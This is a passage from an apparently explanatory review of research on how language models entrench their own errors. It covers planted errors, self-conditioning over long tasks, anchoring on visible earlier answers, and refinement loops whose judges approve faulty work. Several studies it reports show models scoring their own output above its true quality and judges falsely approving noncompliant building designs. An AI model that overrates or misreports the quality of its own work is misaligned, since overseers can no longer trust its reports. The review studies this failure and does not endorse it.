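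So the 64.5% does not estimate how often models in normal use fail to fix mistakes that they could fix, and Tsui says so. The formula cannot produce that estimate from the natural errors either, because they were all errors that the model had failed to correct. The blind spot would be 100% whatever the model did with the user's version. The 4.3% to 10.8% range comes from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and it is a lower bound on the share of missed errors that they had the knowledge to catch.

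The figures were much higher for natural errors in the snowballing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of their own false claims in a new session. But those claims were short, such as a wrong factor of a number. A flawed solution to a competition problem is harder to check, and the model is more likely to have made the mistake because it didn't know how to solve the problem. The share of its natural mistakes that a model can fix seems to depend heavily on why it made them.

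### A history full of wrong answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens as mistakes accumulate, as they can in a long agent run. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model has to add that word's number to a running total and reply with the new total.

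A turn counts as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Suppose the total should be 57 but the model has written 60, and the next word is worth −31. An answer of 29 counts as correct. Without this rule, one early slip would make every later answer wrong, and no one could tell from the scores whether the model was making new mistakes.

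New mistakes became more common as the turns went on. Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect on the first turn when it had to answer directly, but more than half of its runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would take about 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. The simple chain model assumes a constant error rate, so it underestimates how quickly mistakes appear here.

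Accuracy could be falling because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length alone reduced it. With the length held fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so the errors reduced it too. They call this second effect "self-conditioning".

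Larger models coped better with long tasks. The three largest, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 if their history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training teaches a language model to produce a likely continuation of its text, and after a page of wrong sums, that may well be another wrong sum. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at it, which would explain why making models larger didn't remove the problem. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

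The accuracy of the reasoning versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the setup deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they worked out each new turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to the earlier answers.

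Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, but had no special training for it, still did worse after a flawed history. Asking models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra text soon filled the available context. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made errors during the recheck. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped more, though this is possible only because each total depends on just the one before it.

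The reasoning models may have had a way to recover from errors that many agents lack. Every word and number was still available to them, so they could in principle ignore their earlier answers and start again from the original data. A researcher model in Open Deep Research can't do this with an earlier finding, because it lacks most of the source material.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in labelled failures of real agents. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures in a test of general assistant tasks, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because the researchers picked out descriptions of agents repeating earlier mistakes and could not rerun the tasks with a correct history.

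### Bad openings that models wrote themselves

A simple way to avoid artificial errors is to reuse a model's failed attempts. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) does this with problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For each model, the researchers picked one wrong answer to each of ten problems that the model sometimes solved. They kept the first 15% of each answer and had the model continue it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started the same problems from scratch. The researchers call this the "prefix dominance trap".

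Some gap is unavoidable in a test like this, because a model's normal accuracy is an average over all the openings it might write, and those that led to wrong answers will tend to be worse than average. The size of the gap is informative because it shows how much the first 15% of the text can affect the final answer. The researchers didn't identify the mistake in each opening, so some openings may contain no false statement, only an unpromising method. The test also used only ten problems per model.

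The same paper tests a remedy in which several attempts run in parallel. At regular intervals, each attempt summarizes its progress in at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and reads summaries from some of the others. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the remedy narrowed the gap from 19.88 points to 7.81.

This fits Tsui's results, because a claim from another attempt reaches the model as someone else's work. Tsui suggests that passing work between agents could help for this reason. But the summaries also add new information, possibly including the right method, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the models became better at checking their own openings.

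Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept much more of the original reasoning. They cut each attempt three quarters of the way through and had the model write the rest again. The model usually didn't reach the same wrong answer again, which suggests that a flawed prefix doesn't usually lock in its conclusion. Across five reasoning models and four sets of problems, the same wrong answer returned in 14% to 62% of cases, and it returned more than half the time in only 3 of the 20 pairings of model and problem set. Right answers returned in 45% to 96% of cases.

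A model that didn't return to the old answer hadn't necessarily recovered, because its new answer could also be wrong. The averages also leave out problems that a model got right every time or wrong every time. They therefore miss any misconception that leads a model to the same wrong answer on every attempt, which is the kind of error that redoing the work is least likely to fix.

Iwase and colleagues use the difference between right and wrong answers to improve voting among many attempts, giving more weight to an answer that returns. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which right and wrong answers return. With enough attempts, the weighted vote settles on the right answer if the share of first attempts that are right is above

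$$\frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

GPT-OSS-120B had rates of 66.0% and 22.3% on a set of olympiad-level science questions, which would put the threshold at about 25%, compared with 50% for an ordinary majority vote. This is only a guide, because real questions usually have more than two possible answers. In practice, the method typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting while using a fifth to a quarter as much text. Its advantage shrinks when wrong answers also return reliably.

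### Altered numbers and wrong approaches

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report "robust" self-correction across a range of models, which seems to contradict Tsui's conclusion.

In one experiment, a model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A second model then altered a detail, for instance by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division, and the first model continued from the altered text. One problem is about a worker who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 times and calculated an overtime rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B pointed out that the problem said 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

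The results are less encouraging than the summary. On school mathematics problems, three models with under 30 billion parameters fell from around 90% accuracy to between 9% and 12% when their own text was altered. Three larger models fell from about 95% to between 42% and 66%. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 held up well, dropping from 96.4% to 89.3%.

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on school problems from the same collection. After a planted error in its own reply, Llama solved 43.1% of the problems in Silver and colleagues' study and 27.5% in Tsui's, while Qwen solved 41.8% and 58.0%. The averages for the two models are almost identical, at about 42% and 43%, so the measurements hardly conflict. Silver and colleagues find the results surprisingly high compared with the expectation that ordinary models barely correct themselves, while Tsui finds them low compared with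 how well the same models correct a user's errors.

The difference between these planted errors and the bad openings is bigger. R1 lost only 7 points after an altered detail in a school problem, and 2 points on a harder set of mathematics problems, while the reasoning models that continued their own bad openings lost nearly 20. Those models were smaller and their problems harder, which may explain some of the difference, but the type of error probably matters too. An altered number contradicts the question, so rereading the question is enough to expose it, whereas a poor choice of method may contradict nothing on the page. Silver and colleagues say their errors may have been artificially easy to fix, and suggest testing errors that change the whole direction of a solution.

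Planting text can also cause problems unrelated to the error. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the school problems when its own text was altered, but only 24.0% when the altered text came from another model. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't begin its usual self-checking when the text was in an unfamiliar style. The position of the change also matters. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), which covers seven kinds of intervention in open reasoning models, found that early interventions did more damage than late ones, according to Iwase and colleagues.

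Most of these studies count a correct final answer as a recovery, which can hide an error that remains in the reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often gave the correct answer even though a planted error had corrupted their written reasoning. That is fine if the user only wants the answer, but in a refinement loop that carries old drafts forward, the wrong step would still be in the text, and a later round could build on it.

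### Natural mistakes and approved mistakes

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested whether planted errors are a good substitute for natural ones by training models on reasoning with planted errors, each followed by a correction. The models learned to fix planted errors reliably, but this didn't carry over to their own errors, even though the planted ones covered the same general range. The models' own errors depended on the context in which they arose. Tsui's training examples came from reasoning models and so contained natural corrections, but Tsui measured the 76% improvement on planted errors, and the gain on natural ones could be much smaller.

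Some evidence suggests that models also carry unused information about errors they make on their own. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to tell right reasoning from wrong. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the models' own confidence ratings, out of 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right reasoning.

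This looks like Tsui's blind spot, but Tsui's intervention on internal activity produced corrections, whereas Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors. The classifier may partly be detecting hard questions instead of particular mistakes. Iwase and colleagues warn that scores like this one can mix up the two when researchers pool results from different problems. A model could carry a signal that its answer is probably wrong without any information about which step to change.

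Planting errors also removes one of the main differences between models, which is how many errors they make. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines failures that arose naturally. On two tests that include images, reasoning models made logical errors in 32% to 45% of their attempts, compared with 53% to 55% for ordinary models, but the two groups recovered from detected failures at similar rates. The reasoning models' advantage on these tests came from making fewer errors, and an experiment that gives every model the same error would miss it. On tasks that needed longer reasoning, the reasoning models often recovered. Across the study, attempts that contained a self-correction were 39 points more likely to recover from a failure, though this could be partly because mistakes that are easier to notice are also easier to fix.

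None of these experiments includes a judge, so the model always continues from an error that nothing has approved. This is their most important omission for the study of error entrenchment. Approval could make an error harder to correct, since a model told that a step has passed a check has a reason to leave it alone. Researchers could test this by planting the same error with and without a note that it had passed.

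Approval also changes which errors are left to fix. Suppose a generator makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a judge misses 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones, so it approves 5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. If the generator can later correct 90% of obvious errors but only 10% of subtle ones, it would fix half of the original 100 but only about 19% of the 45 that the judge approved. An experiment that planted a representative sample of the generator's errors would therefore overestimate how many errors the generator corrects when it builds on approved work.

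## Experiments that show or hide a model's earlier answers

To measure anchoring, researchers keep the question and evidence the same and change only whether the model can see its earlier answer. For a short question, that answer adds no new evidence, because the model produced it from information it already had. If seeing it changes what the model says next, the model is giving it too much weight. The better experiments also control for prompt length, because hiding an answer can shorten the prompt, and for random variation, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

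### Stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model then received advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or say nothing. When the model gave its final answer, it could still see its first answer in half of the conditions. In the other half, the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

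These are the rates at which Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.) Part of the gap is harmless, because without advice the model has no new information and its changes of answer are mostly random variation, which disappears when it can see its first answer. The top row matters more, because the same criticism changed the model's answer less than half as often when its first answer was visible.

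Kumaran and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two options. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but with the answer visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high. They call this choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people.

To test whether the model was just copying its old answer without rereading the question, the researchers used a task it always got right, saying which of two numbers is even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the answers it had actually given, so it was still processing the question. But it let the wrong answer stand about a quarter of the time, although misleading advice may explain some of those cases.

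Text in the prompt might also outweigh facts that a model has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.

Telling the model that the first answer came from a different language model did remove the bias. The model then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Tsui's experiment could not separate the effect of who made an error from the effect of where the turn ends. Here the model always answers in a new turn, so authorship seems to have an effect of its own.

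The same model also gave too much weight to criticism. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. But when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, an adviser with 70% accuracy changed its mind more than half the time unless its confidence was above 96%. For an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose advice is worthless, the threshold was still 77%. On average, criticism moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it by about the right amount.

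These two biases explain how one model can both stick to its answers and give them up too easily. Seeing its own answer makes it too confident, and criticism makes it lose too much confidence. After criticism, its confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when that answer was hidden but 9 points too high when it was visible. If this carries over to refinement loops, the model is likely to keep a wrongly approved draft, because it can see the draft and receives no criticism of it. It may also abandon a correct draft that the judge wrongly rejects.

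GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their earlier answers more often when they could see them. These are old models answering short questions, so the exact rates will not apply to current agents.

A visible number can influence a model even if it isn't the model's own answer. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. Other tests mentioned an irrelevant number before the question. By their criteria, 11 models showed anchoring on between 22% and 61% of questions, and the two reasoning models were the least affected. None of the remedies they tried removed the effect. Giving a model another turn to improve its answer made anchoring slightly more common in both models tested this way.

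### Two routes to the same position

In the 3-SAT search described earlier, the right next decision depends only on which variables currently have values, what those values imply and which alternatives the search has already tried. Phua and colleagues tested whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, would learn to ignore how the search reached that point. They trained a small transformer on records of a solver at work, so that it read all the earlier decisions before making the next one, much as an agent reads its own log.

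They then compared the network's choices in 28,420 pairs of cases with the same position but different histories. It preferred the same action in only 71.4% of them. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because there can be several good choices of which variable to set next. But the network became less accurate without its history in a narrower test, where it only had to decide whether to continue or backtrack. Phua and colleagues call this dependence on earlier steps "history entanglement", and it does the most damage when it causes false pruning.

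Their solution is an attention mask. A transformer processes each piece of text by drawing on earlier pieces, and a mask blocks some of those connections. Here, the text consists of the problem followed by one block for each decision, and the mask lets each block draw on the problem and itself but not on earlier decisions. For the comparison of histories, the numbering of the text also restarted with each block, so the network received no information about how much had come before. Two histories that led to the same position then had to produce the same choice, and they did in every pair.

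The researchers also tried removing the history entirely, giving each network only the problem and the current position. The masked network solved 93.4% of problems. The ordinary one solved 4.8%, down from 16.5% with its history, so hiding the past made it worse. It had learned to rely on the history and could not do without it. The design itself was not the obstacle, because an ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate positions solved 93.0%. Leaving out random parts of the history during training did not help. (With the full history in place, the masked network solved only 28.9%, which Phua and colleagues attribute to the length of the text and not its content.)

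This clean result depended on a conventional program that worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote out the position in full. A research agent rarely has such a complete description of its current state. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing and rebuilding a language model's context at every step as a rough equivalent, but they did not test this. Rebuilding the context would also not remove a mistake in the description itself. If the rebuilt context for the snooker agent listed the 2021 final as established, the agent would still be working on the wrong match.

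### Early answers in a conversation

Laban and colleagues studied instructions revealed over several turns by splitting each task into small pieces. In one example, a boy can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to find how long he needs to have 60. The first message in the split version is a question about how long it will be before he is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the rate, the target and the melting.

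Before a model learns about the melting, it can calculate an answer of three hours, when the correct answer is five. Laban and colleagues blame early answers like this one, in which the model guesses at missing details.

The average loss was 39% of a model's score on the same task with full instructions. Rewording explains little of this, since models given all the pieces in one list kept 95.1% of their original performance. Each model attempted each task ten times. Its best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but success depended much more on how the conversation went. Two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Their replies were a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

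One of the paper's smaller tests comes close to comparing a model with and without its earlier answers. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four tasks when it received all the pieces in one list, and 59.1% when they came over several turns. When the user repeated all the pieces at the end of the conversation, it scored 76.6%. It then had the same complete list as in the first case, plus the earlier conversation, which seems to have lowered its score by about 14 points even though the model also had extra attempts. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was about 18 points.

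Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame misread intent instead. They argue that a model can reasonably answer an incomplete request by guessing what a typical user wants, but goes wrong when it takes the user's next message as confirmation of the guess instead of a correction. In their version of the test, GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% with full instructions to 48.5%. Adding a mediator, a model that rewrites the whole conversation as one explicit request for the assistant to answer, raised GPT-5.2 to 72.6% and two other models by 20 and 21 points. A tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini by only 3 points, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

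However, the mediator also hides the assistant's earlier answers. One of the paper's sample rules is to take details only from the user and ignore what the AI said. The improvement therefore fits both explanations. Liu and colleagues also argue that the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify what the user wants. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, where the user eventually supplies every piece of information and models do well when given the same pieces in a list.

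To separate the two explanations, a test would need to give the assistant the rewritten request while leaving its old answers visible. The GPT-4o result comes close to this and suggests that a clear request solves only part of the problem.

### A second look in a new session

If a model's earlier context makes it a poor judge of its own work, a simple remedy is to have the work reviewed in a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts under four conditions. Each piece contained five planted errors. Song scored the reviews using F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the review found.

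| Review | What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The work and the full history | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | The work, the full history and the first review | 21.7% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over the single review as well, but the revised version withdraws that claim because it rested on one run and because Song excluded another run whose records might not have been genuine model output.

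The result that holds up is relevant to entrenchment because the model could see its own first review when it did the second in the same session. It had, in effect, already approved anything the first review missed. The repeated review reported about as many problems as the single one, but fewer of them were real. This would be expected if a model tends to stick to its own verdict, though the experiment can't confirm it. The same-session reviews were also in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, which could have affected both the reviews and the scoring.

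Even in the best condition, the model found only 27% of the planted errors. A new session may remove the model's bias towards its own work, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacked.

### What goes missing with the past

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using Laban and colleagues' split instructions and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replayed 2,973 conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

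Hiding the models' earlier replies raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Receiving the instructions in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224, so hiding the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss. In a smaller sample, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain, so a shorter prompt was not the reason.

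The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong result, hiding the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 out of 1,924 conversations, or 5.6 percentage points. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell by 0.133 on tasks that involved writing code. Perhaps an incomplete draft of a program is still useful to build on, whereas a tool call with guessed details mostly gets in the way.

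Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the benefit, because most of these conversations had failed outright and could only improve, and each had about six chances to do so. For 40 of them, the researchers compared each replacement with a plain rerun. Removing a reply helped in 57 cases, hurt in 35 and made no difference in 127. A reply's recency barely predicted whether removing it would help, so a rule such as "forget the oldest replies" is unlikely to pick out the harmful ones.

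Hiding earlier answers may help more consistently on other tasks. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that removing earlier replies from conversations about videos raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

In real conversations, unlike split instructions, users change the subject and refer back to what the model wrote. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs to compare ways of shortening the history. Deleting everything before the latest message made responses much worse. Keeping the user's messages but hiding the model's replies lowered quality modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary was often better than keeping the full text.

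They also looked for cases where an earlier reply had contaminated a later one. In one example, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. Another model labelled 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies as having problems of this kind. For the 96 replies in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the history with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is otherwise not very surprising, because a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed.

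The success of summaries is encouraging for ordinary chat, where they remove clutter. They are riskier in long chains of work, because a one-sentence summary can keep a wrong conclusion and drop the details that could have shown it was wrong.

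## Tests of refinement loops with different judges

To measure a judge's effect on a refinement loop, researchers run the loop with different judges and keep the generator, tasks and maximum number of rounds the same. They compare the results with a standard that was not available to the loop, such as a known answer or a human rating. They count repairs (wrong work made right), regressions (right work made wrong) and false acceptances (wrong work the judge approved).

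Papers report false acceptance either as the share of wrong steps that the judge approves or as the share of approved steps that are wrong, and the two are easy to confuse. In the ten-step chain described earlier, the first was 30% and the second was 3.2%. The first measures the judge alone, while the second shows how far to trust an approval and rises when the generator makes more mistakes, even if the judge stays the same.

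### Early studies of self-correction

The early studies, from 2023 and 2024, mostly asked whether a model could improve its work with no judge but itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared this with a loop that stopped as soon as the answer matched an answer key. These are some of their results after up to two rounds of revision, with models that are now long out of date:

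| Model and task | First answer | Model judges itself | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column can't be lower than the first, because a loop that stops at every right answer never replaces one with a wrong answer. An answer key helps even a model that guesses. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that picked at random among the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its wrong answers within two more tries. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. The gain is therefore poor evidence that the model could find its own errors.

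Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. On the rest, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one, partly because it started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones. But a model that could tell which of its answers were right would have kept them, and Huang and colleagues conclude that these models could not reliably judge their own answers.

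Some apparent successes of self-correction came from a weak first prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task of writing a text that includes a long list of given words. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better prompt for the first draft, the draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set conditions for a fair test that avoids such problems. The loop must not use an answer key, and the first draft should have instructions and tools as good as those for the revision. Anyone who wants to show that self-correction beats other methods must also compare them using a similar amount of computation. This matters because asking a model more times also helps. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, copies of a model that debated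 each other scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model improving its work on general tasks just by prompting itself for feedback. Loops did work when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when developers had trained the model on many corrections. They also worked on a few tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

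### Scores that drift above the real quality

A common safeguard against regressions is to accept a revision only if the judge gives it a higher score than the version it would replace. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested this rule with models that scored their own work. They measured each model's bias as the average gap between its score $\hat{s}_i$ for an output and the output's true quality $s_i$:

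$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{s}_i - s_i).$$

A positive bias means the model scores its own output too high. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25.

In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. Its first draft described "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". A human rater and GPT-4 both scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation said "four non-diabetic rats" but was otherwise the same. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation 0, so its bias on this sentence had grown from 0 to 11.

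The acceptance rule is meant to protect good drafts, but it also protects any draft that the judge has overrated. No revision can score higher than 0, so the loop can never replace a faulty translation that the judge has scored 0, even with a perfect one.

Over ten rounds on a set of such translations, GPT-4's bias, measured against human scores, rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6. The human scores did not really improve. They came from one graduate student, who rated 50 examples per round, but an automatic measure of translation quality gave similar results.

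Xu and colleagues call the effect "self-bias" and attribute it to models favouring their own output. But some of the growth would occur even with an impartial judge. Suppose every revision is as good as the first draft, and the judge's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Keeping the highest-scoring of 11 drafts would produce a score about 4.8 points too high, because the rule favours drafts that the judge scored too high. The same study found a similar effect without revision. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.75 when it scored a single draft and 20.9 when it picked its favourite from 32 drafts.

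Selection is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated another system's translations until they paraphrased them in their own style. Their bias then rose, mostly because the paraphrases were worse and the models did not lower their scores to match. When the models revised their own translations, the text also became more fluent, which may have misled them about its accuracy.

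Accurate feedback removed most of the problem. A separate scoring model with access to a reference translation gave the generator the location and severity of its errors, but not the corrections. With this feedback, GPT-4 was able to fix the translation in the example about the mice, and its human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1.

Researchers still use the acceptance rule, sometimes with a safeguard. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) applies the rule to translating mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read. As long as the proof checker rejects the version the loop has kept, the next revision can start from a candidate the loop has not accepted. This safeguard keeps an early verdict from tying the search to one version.

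### What changed with reasoning models

Developers now train many models to check their work, so part of the loop in the early studies now happens within a single response. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that reward a model for detecting and correcting its mistakes over several turns. Such training satisfies one of Kamoi and colleagues' conditions for success, so the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves is out of date.

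Much of the checking still changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines what reasoning models write after they first reach a possible answer. Over 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The second figure understates how often the models fix wrong answers, because it is a share of all the passages, including many that follow an answer that is already right. But the models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, and efficient checking would do the opposite.

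A model can also keep its first answer after reasoning that should test it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares answers that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave with and without reasoning. With full reasoning, the model often repeated the wrong answer it had given without reasoning. It may have anchored on a preference it had before it began reasoning, or it may not have known the right answer, and the comparison doesn't show which.

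Models refine their answers better with outside feedback. *RefineBench* (2025) has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, each with a checklist for marking the answers. Most models, including reasoning models, gained little from five turns of refining on their own, but most improved a lot when told what to fix. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another survey, identifies the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck. It adds that a critic can't point out missing information if it lacks the same knowledge as the generator.

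### Judges without the necessary evidence

A better judge might therefore need more evidence as well as more skill. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that designs the structural frames of buildings in *Vibe Building*. A program tries different column sizes, and if even the thickest columns fail, a language model chooses a larger change, such as adding a wall that resists sideways forces. The judge is normally a structural simulator, which calculates how the frame responds to gravity, wind and earthquakes, then checks the results against the building code.

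For the comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a language model instead of the simulator to judge the designs. This judge received the brief, the limits in the code and the dimensions of the design, but none of the simulator's output. Each version of the loop made three attempts at the same 60 buildings, and the simulator checked the final designs.

| Judge | Designs approved | Designs that complied | Approvals that were wrong |
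|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 77.78% | 77.78% | 0% |
| Same language model as the generator | 49.44% | 20.56% | 58.43% |
| Stronger language model | 40.00% | 17.22% | 56.94% |

The loop with the simulator produced 140 compliant designs in 180 attempts, and the other 40 ended without an approved design. When the generator's own model was the judge, the loop approved 89 designs, of which 37 complied and 52 did not, and the other 91 attempts ended without an approved design. The switch therefore led to 103 fewer compliant designs. False approvals can explain about half of that loss, and the other half matches the rise in attempts that ended with no approval. Jiang and colleagues also classify 44.41% of this loop's evaluations as wasted on misdirected repairs, so the bad judge did about as much damage by misdirecting the search as by ending it too soon.

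The simulator's perfect record was guaranteed, because the same calculation served as the judge in the loop and as the standard afterwards. The language models had to guess the outcome of that calculation without seeing it, which explains why a stronger model was hardly any better. The result is good evidence against asking a model to approve a structure without the simulator's output, but it doesn't show how well a model would judge if it had that output.

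Another part of the study covered four coding agents that could call the simulator as a tool but decided for themselves when to stop. One of them, Claude Code running the model GLM 5.2 Fast, produced compliant designs 86.92% of the time, compared with 76.92% for the loop in which the simulator made the final decision. With other models, the agents did much worse, down to 5.13%, while the loop stayed between 76.92% and 91.28%. These systems differed in more than the judge, so the comparison does not isolate the judge's effect. Still, it suggests that giving the simulator sole authority makes results steadier across models, and that a capable agent with access to the same evidence can do well without that constraint.

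Even an exact judge can approve poor work if its checks are incomplete. On the main set of 130 buildings, one model's designs passed the simulator's checks 91.28% of the time, but only 35.64% also passed separate tests with recorded earthquakes and wind and met a rule about the proportions of beams. The loop tends to solve problems by thickening the columns, which also makes the beams deeper, until they are too deep for their length, a fault the simulator didn't check for. When Jiang and colleagues built the beam rule into the loop, the share that passed the simulator's checks fell to 61.54%, but the share that passed everything rose to 45.38%.

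### When the judge can read the rules

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, tested the intermediate case, a language model with varying amounts of evidence. Their system answers questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin by writing database queries. A query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. For example, one query about motorcycles used BIKEFLAG, which records bicycles, instead of CYCLFLAG, the correct column.

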